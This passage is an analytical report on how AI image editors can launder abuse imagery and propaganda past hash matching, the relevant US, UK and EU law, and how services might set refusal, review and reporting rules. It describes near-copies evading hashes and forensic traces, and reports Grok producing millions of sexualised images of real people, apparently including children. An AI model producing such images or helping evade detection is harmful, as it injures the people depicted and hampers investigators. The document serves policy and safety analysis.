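The average guaranteed distance was about 0.3. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of 0.2 levels out of 255. Nano Banana 2, the most faithful editor in the reproduction test by Yang, Li and colleagues, typically changed values by about 8 levels, or 40 times as much. The guarantee therefore does not cover near-copies from image editors. A hash may still match them, but measuring how often would require a test with real editor outputs, which Sun and colleagues did not run.

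### Mass-produced variants of propaganda

Hash lists save work when people share the same picture many times, because moderators need to review it only once. Generative editing could weaken that advantage by making it easy to produce a new version for every post.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, calls this "media spawning". It warns that an extremist could turn one picture or video into thousands of variants that get past hash matching. Its director, Adam Hadley, told WIRED that this "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution", according to Mezha.Media's *How extremists use generative artificial intelligence for propaganda* (2023). ADF Magazine (2026) repeated the warning.

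The size of the problem depends on how different the variants are. If they keep the original's layout, one hash with some tolerance may match most of them. If each variant falls outside that tolerance, moderators have to find and review every one. Adding each to the list achieves little because the next post will use another. Raising the tolerance would catch more variants but would also produce more false matches with lawful pictures that use the same images, such as those in news reports.

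In an early review, Tech Against Terrorism examined 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist channels. It described the examples it found as tentative experimentation, though it expected more serious use to follow. These examples included posters based on pictures that were probably AI-generated. Unlike thousands of versions of an existing picture, a new poster has no listed original to match, so a service has to rely on classifiers, which have been much less accurate for hateful and extremist pictures than for nudity.

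## What the law says about real, altered and synthetic pictures

Redrawing a prohibited photograph with AI rarely makes it lawful. In the United States, however, whether a picture shows a real child can determine which crime prosecutors charge, and sometimes whether they can charge one at all. This matters less in Britain and the European Union, whose definitions of abuse imagery include realistic computer-generated pictures.

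### Three ways to meet the American definition

US federal law still uses the older term "child pornography" for CSAM. Under section 2256(8) of the federal criminal code, a sexually explicit picture can meet the definition in three ways:

- **It involved a real child.** The production of the picture used a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, in the wording that Selig (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, quotes from the statute.
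- **It looks real.** A digital or computer-generated picture is, or is "indistinguishable from", a picture of a minor engaging in such conduct. An ordinary viewer would have to conclude that it shows an actual child, so drawings and cartoons do not count.
- **It alters a real child's picture.** Someone has created or changed the picture to make it appear that an identifiable minor is engaging in such conduct.

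A near-copy of an abuse photograph should meet the first test, because someone abused a child to make the picture that the editor redrew. A defence lawyer might argue that the only relevant "production" was the redrawing, which involved no child. Prosecutors could then try the third test if the child's face or another feature is still recognisable as that of an actual person. They would not have to prove the child's name.

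The second test seems the easiest to meet but is the weakest constitutionally. Congress wrote it after the Supreme Court, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), struck down an earlier version that covered any picture that "appears to be" of a minor. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two wordings. As of that paper, no court had ruled on whether the new one was constitutional.

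The Supreme Court's reasons for allowing bans on child abuse imagery explain why a near-copy differs from a fictional picture. In 1982 the Court allowed states to ban the sale of such imagery even if it was not legally obscene. It reasoned that the pictures are a permanent record of a child's abuse, that their circulation adds to the harm, and that the trade gives people a motive to make more. In 1990 it extended this reasoning to possession at home. In *Free Speech Coalition* it held that the reasoning does not cover pictures made without any real child. Producing those pictures has no victim, whereas a near-copy of an abuse photograph has a victim in the child originally photographed.

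### United States v. Anderegg

On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these precedents to AI-generated pictures in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026). According to the opinion, the government alleges that Anderegg used text prompts in Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of sexual pictures of children and sent some to a minor. The government conceded that the pictures in the charges did not depict an actual child.

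Prosecutors charged Anderegg under section 1466A, an obscenity law that applies whether or not the child depicted exists. A picture is obscene if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Producing or distributing obscene pictures can be a crime, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court protected their private possession at home.

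The government argued that AI pictures had made it much harder to prove that abuse imagery shows actual children. The Supreme Court had rejected the same argument in 2002, so the Seventh Circuit considered itself bound by the old precedents despite its misgivings about them, and it upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the pictures remained.

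The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin unless the full Seventh Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns it. It covers only wholly fictional pictures, so it would not protect someone who kept a near-copy of a real abuse photograph. In a separate opinion, two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for new guidance. They cited a warning that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse by making them look computer-generated.

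The table summarises federal law on sexually explicit pictures of children after *Anderegg*.

| Picture | Private possession at home | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of real abuse, or a near-copy of one | Crime | Crime |
| Innocent photograph of a real child, altered to look sexual | Crime | Crime |
| Wholly fictional and obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | Crime |
| Wholly fictional and not obscene | Protected | Protected |

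The law in the second row is less settled than the law in the first. The Supreme Court did not rule on altered photographs in 2002, but it remarked that they affect the interests of real children and so are closer to the pictures it had allowed states to ban. Pfefferkorn concludes from this that the government may criminalise them. She also thinks it may criminalise a generated picture if the model's training data included actual abuse imagery, even if the picture shows no identifiable child.

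### Proving that the child is real

Under the federal child pornography law, a defendant can escape conviction by proving that no actual minor was used to make the picture, unless prosecutors rely on the third test, for altered pictures of identifiable children. On paper, this defence makes the defendant prove the picture's origin. But the Supreme Court warned in *Free Speech Coalition* that making people prove their speech is lawful raises serious constitutional difficulties, so a careful prosecutor would still want evidence that the child is real.

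Courts have often let juries decide whether a picture is real. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors did not always need to call an expert or identify the child, because juries could still tell real pictures from virtual ones. That assumption is much weaker now. A forensic detector may not settle the matter either, because a picture it labels "synthetic" can still involve a real victim.

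The best evidence may be outside the picture. Investigators might find the original photograph on the same device, match the near-copy to a known victim, or recover a provenance record that lists the upload. In a Missouri case, files on the defendant's computer helped to show where the pictures came from. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), a jury convicted him in June 2026 after a trial that covered both child pornography and obscene pictures. All the child pornography depicted real children, while computer data from the obscene pictures showed that he had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors.

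If prosecutors cannot prove that a child is real, they can use the obscenity law instead. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures of children and rejected the defense that the children were fictional. That ruling concerned receipt, so it does not directly conflict with the Seventh Circuit's ruling on possession at home.

But obscenity cases require more proof about the picture's content, and prosecutors have rarely brought them. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn found 7,475 court decisions citing the main child pornography statute and only 138 citing the obscenity one. A successful disguise could therefore move a case from a familiar charge to one that is harder to prove. In the Seventh Circuit, it could defeat a case based only on possession at home.

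### What American services must report and remove

Section 2258A of the same code requires an online provider with actual knowledge of an apparent child pornography offence to report it to NCMEC. Because the offence need only be apparent, the provider does not have to establish whether the child in a near-copy is real. Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report both photographs and realistic generated pictures and leave the authorities to tell them apart.

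The law does not require providers to search for such material, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government forced companies to search users' files, courts might treat the companies as its agents and exclude evidence found without a warrant. Many providers search voluntarily. A federal court order in *United States of America v. Peter Braun* (Eastern District of Wisconsin) describes how Microsoft and Google use hash matching to find suspected abuse imagery. Services have an awkward incentive not to check uploads, because checking will bring duties they could otherwise avoid.

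The main federal law on intimate pictures is the Take It Down Act of 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate pictures of people without their consent, with somewhat different conditions for authentic pictures and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone made with AI or other software, including by altering an authentic picture, and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. A near-copy of a real intimate photograph should count as one or the other, so calling it "generated" would not take it outside the law.

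The Act also requires certain platforms to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". A near-copy may not count as identical, so a victim may have to report it separately. The removal duty applies mainly to platforms where users share content with others, so it may not cover an editor that returns a picture only to the person who uploaded it.

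### Britain's "pseudo-photographs"

The American argument about a picture's origin largely does not arise in British law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and also "pseudo-photographs", images made by any means that appear to be photographs. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse imagery is already illegal. A defendant who persuaded a court that a near-copy was a computer image and not a photograph would normally only move it from one prohibited category to the other.

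The distinction did matter in one related offence. A law against so-called paedophile manuals, which contain advice on abusing children, did not cover advice on making pseudo-photographs. The 2026 Act extends the law to cover that advice.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will also make it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service for creating child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In July 2026 the official text marked this offence as not in force. According to the factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery and will not criminalise AI developers. An ordinary photo editor that occasionally fails to recognise an abuse photograph is therefore an unlikely target.

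A similar offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools for making fake intimate pictures. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied for that use. Anyone charged has a defence if they can prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such pictures without consent. This gives companies a direct legal reason to screen requests and keep records of how well the screening works. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for police on the offence.

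Users can commit crimes too. Creating a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became an offence on 6 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new Act, covers a further technology-related offence of copying an intimate picture that the person had shared only temporarily. A court might well treat a near-copy as a copy here, since the editor would have preserved what the person did not want kept.

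Britain's removal rule covers near-copies better than the American one. The 2026 Act requires platforms to use systems designed to take down a reported intimate picture within 48 hours, along with any other content they identify as "the same, or substantially the same". A sharpened or slightly brightened version should meet that description.

### Detection and reporting in Britain

British rules on detection are becoming stricter, but they focus on what people share with others. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, completed new rules on 16 November 2026, which would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Large platforms would have to look for abuse imagery in publicly shared content, even if nobody has fingerprinted it before (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

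A private upload to an image editor is not publicly shared, so this detection rule would not cover it. If the user then posted the near-copy on a large platform, the platform would have to look for it. A hash list alone would not satisfy the rule, because it also covers new material.

Some services where users share content must also report any child abuse material they detect to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. The law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* describes a new power to regulate illegal AI-generated content under the Online Safety Act, which could add to the duties of AI services.

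### Permission to test

In Britain, as in the United States, laws against abuse imagery also limit the testing of AI models. A minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Hanson (2025) adds in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

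The 2026 Act lets the government create a legal defence for authorised testers. The defence covers CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate pictures. The government can attach conditions and charge fees. The power to create the defence took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no protection until the government makes the regulations and authorises that tester. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the aim was to let technology companies and child safety charities test models before release.

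The Act defines the permitted work as investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether people could use it that way. That wording fits a test of whether a complete editing service returns a near-copy of an abuse photograph. It is less clear whether the wording covers a test of an upload classifier alone, because a classifier creates no picture. The regulations would need to allow both tests for testers to compare upload screening with output screening.

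The United States has no equivalent scheme for authorised testers, which is why OpenAI has asked for legal protection for this work.

### The European Union

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise abuse imagery, which it defines to include "realistic images" of a child as well as depictions of real children. Countries may exempt someone who creates realistic images and keeps them only for private use, with no risk of dissemination. The exemption does not apply if the person used imagery of a real child's abuse to make them, so it cannot cover a near-copy of an abuse photograph.

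A 2024 EU directive on violence against women covers intimate pictures of adults, both authentic ones published without consent and manipulated ones. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

The AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative AI systems in a machine-readable form. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. This exemption could cover a faithful near-copy, depending on how regulators treat a picture that looks unchanged although a model has redrawn every pixel. Two very similar near-copies might then carry different labels, but the labels would not affect whether the pictures were legal to possess.

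The dispute over voluntary scanning in the EU mainly concerns private messages. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of communications, but a temporary rule from 2021 allowed messaging and email services to scan for CSAM despite that protection. In 2024 the EU extended the rule to 3 April 2026. Scanning messages after that date requires a further extension or another legal basis.

A user who uploads a photograph to an image editor is sending it to the service, not to another person, so the confidentiality rule for messages probably does not apply. The General Data Protection Regulation does apply, so the company needs a lawful basis for checking uploads and must limit how it uses and stores the data. If the company also offers private messaging, it cannot assume that the legal basis for checking uploads covers messages.

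### Copyright in a redrawn photograph

Copyright protects the original expression in a photograph, such as its composition, lighting and framing, not the pixels that record it. A near-copy reproduces most of that expression. The user cannot rely on the defence of independent creation, because they gave the editor the photograph. They need permission or an exception, such as fair use in the United States.

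*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) shows that even a much larger visual change may not make a use fair. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol later made a series of coloured portraits from the photograph. In 2016 the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for an issue about Prince. The Supreme Court held that the purpose and character of this use did not favour fair use, because the use was commercial and the portrait served substantially the same purpose as Goldsmith's photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince.

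The case did not involve AI, and the Court ruled only on one licence and one part of the fair use test. But a near-copy differs from its original far less than Warhol's picture did, so someone who sold it for the same purpose would have a weaker fair use argument.

### Which part of a request each law affects

Because possessing CSAM is an offence, the upload is the most important place to check for it. A service that recognises an abuse photograph at upload knows of a likely crime, and in the United States it must report the photograph even if it refuses the edit. A service that checks only outputs may process and store an illegal photograph before detecting it, and may never detect it if the edit fails or the user cancels.

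Possessing intimate pictures of adults is often lawful, and the offence is usually creating, requesting or sharing them without consent. An output check can stop the service from delivering a fake intimate picture, but only after the model has created it. A British service therefore has good reason to check the upload and the instruction before generation, and to use the output check to catch what the first check misses.

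Removal duties begin after someone finds and reports a picture. A platform might need only an exact hash to comply with the American duty to remove identical copies. The British duty also covers substantially similar content, so the platform needs a perceptual hash or a copy-detection model with a tolerance wide enough to include near-copies. None of these checks can establish consent or ownership, so the platform has to rely on the person who reports the picture and give the user a way to contest the report.

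## Where a refusal should trigger

Companies must follow the law in some decisions about abuse imagery, but they choose how to treat most other requests. They can refuse an edit based on the upload, the user's purpose, the finished picture or the kind of person shown.

### Four possible rules

Under an *upload rule*, the service refuses every edit of a prohibited picture. The main argument for it is that nobody has to guess why the user wants the edit. Brightening an abuse photograph produces a fresh copy of it, which adds to the harm even if the user has no further plans. Runway, which offers AI tools for making video and pictures, compares everything its users supply with lists of known abuse imagery and runs a classifier to find new material, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

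Under an *intent rule*, the service refuses when a user shows a harmful purpose. This suits pictures that have both harmful and legitimate uses. For example, an extremist recruiter and a moderator preparing training slides might upload the same propaganda poster. OpenAI (2025) includes such a rule in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The assistant should refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose, even if it would give someone else the same information. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule applies, the assistant should normally assume good intentions, and it should never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. A request to adjust a picture's brightness reveals no purpose, so an intent rule would allow it.

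Under a *result rule*, the service refuses if the finished picture is harmful, even if the request looked innocent. The argument for this rule is that the service is responsible for what it delivers, and suspicious wording is a poor guide to whether the picture will be harmful. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks the request and any uploaded picture, then analyses each finished picture before the user sees it.

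A result rule can prohibit a finished picture based on its content alone, or only if the edit made the upload worse. The two versions give opposite answers for near-copies. A brightened abuse photograph is prohibited under the first version, but the second might allow it as no worse than the upload.

Under a *subject rule*, the service refuses any realistic edit of certain subjects, such as minors, or real people in sexualised settings. Defenders can argue that no classifier can detect consent, so a company that waits for evidence of harm will often act too late. A classifier can at least estimate whether a picture shows a realistic child. OpenAI had such a rule in March 2025, when it did not let users edit uploaded photographs of children.

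Meta did nearly the opposite with Muse Image, an image tool it released in July 2026. Barmann (2026), in *Meta Once Again Steps In It, Releases AI Image Tool*, reports that users could tag any public Instagram account and use that person's photographs in new AI pictures. People who objected had to opt out, and the setting reportedly applied only to new posts, so they had to change older ones individually.

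### Five test cases

The table applies the four rules to five requests. It assumes that the service prohibits abuse imagery, explicit nudity, graphic violence and copyrighted photographs, and that the checks recognise all of these perfectly but cannot determine consent or ownership. The result rule depends only on the finished picture.

| Request | Right answer | Upload rule | Intent rule | Result rule | Subject rule |
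|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten a known abuse image | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (error) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sharpen an adult nude, consent unknown | Depends on consent | Refuse (error if the person consented) | Allow (error if not) | Refuse (error if the person consented) | Refuse (error if the person consented) |
| Blur the faces in a war photograph | Allow | Refuse (error) | Allow | Refuse if wounds still show (error) | Refuse if it shows a child (error) |
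| Remove the background from a family beach photo | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse if it shows a child (error) |
| Restore a copyrighted photo | Depends on the user's rights | Refuse (error if the user has the rights) | Allow (error if not) | Refuse (error if the user has the rights) | Allow (error if the user lacks the rights) |

The intent rule has the most serious flaw, because it lets the service return a clearer abuse image. Yet it is the only rule that always gives the right result for both the war photograph and the beach photo. A result rule that compares the output with the upload would also allow the blurred war photograph, but it too could let the service return the clearer abuse image.

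No rule can reliably decide whether to allow edits of the nude or the copyrighted photo, because the request doesn't contain the deciding fact. The company can only choose which mistake it would rather make. For the nude, a wrong refusal stops someone from editing their own picture, while a wrong approval may give a sharper copy to someone who stole the picture. That favours refusing, at least when the picture matches one that somebody has reported. For the copyrighted photo, allowing the edit is usually better, because the damage is mostly financial and the owner can still seek removal or payment later.

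The upload rule would also perform worse in practice than it does in the table. A real classifier may mistake a photo of a child in swimwear for an abuse image, and because actual abuse images are rare, many of the images it flags will be false positives.

A single rule for all images makes little sense because the mistakes differ too much. An upload rule suits abuse imagery, because no instruction makes the edit acceptable. For violent pictures and propaganda, the purpose and effect of the edit matter more. A subject rule is most useful for requests to sexualise a photograph of a real person, where the upload may be innocent.

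### Whether editing a picture the user already has adds harm

A user who asks for a brighter version of a picture already has the picture, so the edit may seem to add no harm. OpenAI's Model Spec uses this argument to justify an exception for material that users supply. Under this exception, the assistant should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse such material, for example by translating, summarising, classifying or reformatting a text, even if it would normally not produce the material itself. OpenAI reasons that "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal" and that many simpler tools can do the same job. It also names content moderation as a legitimate use.

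The exception has several limits:

- It never covers sexual content involving minors, whether real or fictional. This is the only category that OpenAI calls "prohibited", and the ban explicitly includes transformations.
- The assistant may use only what the user has supplied. It must not add disallowed content, refine dangerous details or fill in missing parts.
- The user has to provide the content itself. The assistant may not fetch it from a link or a title.
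- OpenAI's other policies still apply, so a user who reveals an illicit purpose should get a refusal.
- A good cause, such as research, does not entitle the user to new disallowed material.

OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to supply their material, because its terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. It handles misuse outside the model, through measures such as blocking requests and responding to reports.

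OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". The exception may therefore have survived, but its wording and limits could have changed.

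The October 2025 text is clear that the assistant must refuse the abuse image and may produce the blurred war photograph. The adult nude is harder. The exception covers "sensitive" content, which includes erotica and gore, and the assistant is supposed to assume that the user has the necessary rights. But an editor that sharpens a blurred picture has to invent plausible detail, and OpenAI forbids the assistant to create or infer missing parts. Cropping the same picture would fit the exception better.

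In practice, OpenAI's editor has been stricter than the Model Spec. In the EditSafetyBench experiment, it blocked most edits of sexual pictures, even when the instruction was harmless. The Model Spec describes how the model should behave, but the filters around the model can follow other rules.

The argument that a transformation adds no harm works only if the new version can do nothing that the old one couldn't. This is often true of text. Someone who asks for a translation of a threatening letter wants to understand it, and nobody identifies the sender by the translation's exact words.

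Services identify a prohibited photograph by comparing its hash with a list, and investigators look for the camera's noise pattern or a record of the file's origin. A near-copy shows the same scene but may lack some or all of these traces. In experiments, laundering made the camera harder to identify and led some detectors to label real photographs synthetic. The user therefore gains a version of the picture that is harder to trace. Any harm falls on the person shown and those trying to help them, so it doesn't matter that the user could already see the picture.

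Text and pictures differ in degree. Paraphrasing can hide the source of a stolen essay, and translation can bring propaganda to new readers. Conversely, a near-copy of a picture is less of a problem if it still matches a perceptual hash, but nobody has published how often copies from commercial editors still match.

Refusals by company-run AI tools can still stop many near-copies, even though some offenders will run a downloaded model themselves. Reports to NCMEC show that many people upload abuse files to tools run by companies that can detect them.

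For lawful pictures, a company could answer part of the objection by preserving the evidence of origin that the edit removes. It could attach a provenance record that points to the original photograph and keep a hash of the upload. The record can disappear when someone shares the file, but the company could still tell investigators that the output came from a photograph.

The assumption about users' rights is also weaker for pictures. An intimate photograph usually shows someone who is not part of the conversation and never agreed to OpenAI's terms. If the user lies about having permission, the person pictured bears most of the harm.

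### The Grok image-editing episode

The events on X in early 2026 show what can happen when a popular editor has weak rules about real people, although they involved harmful alterations rather than near-copies. X had added an editing feature based on xAI's chatbot Grok. It let users alter online pictures of real people with simple text instructions, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

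A press article in the hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports that use of Grok's image feature grew after Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. Users then asked Grok's account to alter pictures, in many cases to remove the clothing of women and children, and the account posted the results publicly. Grok generated more than 4.4 million pictures between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

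The New York Times estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online harm, estimated that it produced about 3 million sexualised pictures over 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

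The CCDH's figure came from a sample of 20,000 pictures, of which an AI tool classified 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised. The researchers applied this share to the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok had made. Random error is small for the overall total because the sample is so large, but it matters more for the pictures of children, where the estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. Random error alone could easily make the true figure a fifth higher or lower.

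The definition of "sexualised" probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that the CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included people in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with images made from text alone. The number of real people whose photographs users altered is therefore unknown.

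X at first focused on punishing users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in early January X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing pictures to paying users. Engadget remarks that this merely made it a premium feature. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

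This last measure, a narrow subject rule, fitted the problem better than an upload rule would have. Many uploads were ordinary pictures of clothed people, which a filter for prohibited photographs would have let through. An intent rule could have caught the blunt requests to remove clothing, but a request for beachwear could sound like a request for a fashion picture.

There is little evidence on how well the restriction worked. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. This shows that pictures were not removed, but not necessarily that Grok was still making new ones. Grok Imagine's high refusal rate in the MIRAGE test that month also does not show whether the restriction worked, because the test measured sensitivity to the uploaded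 picture, and an undressing request usually starts with an unremarkable picture.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok. In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The investigation was apparently still open nine months later, since an update on 14 October included the latest on the "Grok investigation" (Ofcom, 2026). Barmann links to a March report on teenagers who sued xAI, alleging that third-party apps powered by Grok had created sexualised deepfakes. If the allegation is true, a rule that X applies only on its own platform would not cover images made through those apps.

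### What strict upload rules cost other users

A strict upload rule is most likely to harm people with legitimate reasons to handle sensitive pictures. A parent may want to crop a photograph of a child's rash before sending it to a doctor. A journalist may need to hide the faces of prisoners, and a moderator may want to mask the worst part of a picture before showing it to colleagues. The OpenAI and Google image editors in EditSafetyBench refused some requests of this kind.

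For many of these users, a refusal is only an inconvenience, because any basic photo program can crop a picture or put a black box over a face on the user's own device. This is often the better method for news photographs and evidence, since the program changes only the selected area, while a generative editor may redraw everything. A company could also give verified newsrooms and moderation teams accounts with different settings, but it would have to prevent abuse of those accounts.

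A refusal does much more harm if the service also bans or reports the user. A survivor might upload a picture of their own abuse while seeking help, unaware that this could close their account or bring a police inquiry. OpenAI's Model Spec lets the assistant discuss a user's account of abuse in non-graphic terms, but much stricter rules apply if the survivor adds the picture. In its guide for developers, OpenAI recommends directing children to services that can help with removal, including Report Remove in Britain. Someone who wants a picture removed can also use Take It Down or StopNCII.org without sending the picture to anyone.

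Human review can correct a filter's mistaken flags, but it means a stranger looks at a private picture. A filter for abuse imagery is most likely to make these mistakes with family bath photographs and lawful nudes, which are among the pictures people would least like strangers to see.

People may also look at private uploads for reasons unrelated to safety. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (September 2026) summarised an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Microsoft's image editor. Contractors received a user's instruction, the original picture and two edited versions, and chose the better edit. They judged whether Copilot had made the requested change, left the rest of the picture alone and avoided visible defects. At least hundreds of people did this work.

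Some of the assignments contained upskirt photographs or requests to put people in sexual positions. One contractor said that faces were "always uncensored" and that many requests were "dubiously consensual". But the contractors' job was to rate how well Copilot had carried out a request, not whether it should have. Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as described in its terms of use, including to improve its products. The people in these photographs therefore lost some privacy without the protection of a safety review.

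A company that introduces safety review can limit the loss of privacy by showing reviewers only flagged pictures, blurring them at first, and hiding user details the decision doesn't require. It should also tell users clearly that people may see their uploads.

### From refusing an edit to reporting a user

Refusing an edit, sending a picture to a reviewer, banning an account and reporting a person have very different consequences, so they should not all depend on the same score. Suppose that p is the probability that a flagged picture is prohibited. Taking a step brings a benefit B if the picture is prohibited and causes a harm C if it isn't. The step is worthwhile on average when

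p · B > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (B + C)

If stopping an abuse image is worth 99 times as much as avoiding one wrongly refused edit, the service should refuse whenever p is above 1%. If a wrongful ban does four times as much harm as a correct ban does good, the threshold for a ban is 80%. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why a weak signal can justify refusing an edit without justifying a ban.

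| Step | What a mistake does | Reasonable basis for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the edit | The user loses one edit | A classifier score or a match with a list |
| Send to a reviewer | A stranger sees a private picture | A higher score or a match with a list |
| Ban the account | The user loses access and perhaps saved work | A reviewer's confirmation or repeated violations |
| Report the user | An innocent person may face a police inquiry | A reviewer's finding that the picture appears to show abuse |

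The hardest decision is when to report. A report may rescue a child but can do great damage if it is mistaken, and US law requires one once a company knows of an apparent offence. A very high threshold would protect innocent users but leave more children at risk. Prompt review is usually better, because it makes the company more certain whether to report. Runway reviews all flagged content by hand and reports confirmed abuse imagery, which led to 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025.

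On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for abuse imagery, free to organisations it approves. The company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded pictures than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct.

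Reviewers at fal, an early user of the tool, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse imagery. That rate is impressive for such rare material and easily justifies refusing an edit. But if fal had automatically reported every user behind those flags, more than a quarter of the reports would have concerned pictures that its reviewers did not confirm. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when the flag was correct.

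An organisation must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC before it can obtain the classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST provides a free review tool called Coop. OpenAI also published an evaluation of the classifier, which is rare in this field. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms had previously relied on only a few opaque classifiers, and that the published results give them information they need to use such a system effectively. Without error rates, a company can't sensibly decide which scores should lead to a refusal and which to a review.

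OpenAI introduced more gradual penalties in ChatGPT at the same time. When someone tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities. The company consulted abuse-prevention organisations, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation.

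The warning gives someone who has not yet obtained abuse material a chance to stop. A person who uploads an abuse photograph to an editor already has it, so there is much less reason to begin with a warning once a reviewer has confirmed what the picture shows. A refusal alone would also leave that person free to try another service. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. Sharing makes accuracy even more important, because one company's mistake could affect how others treat the same user.
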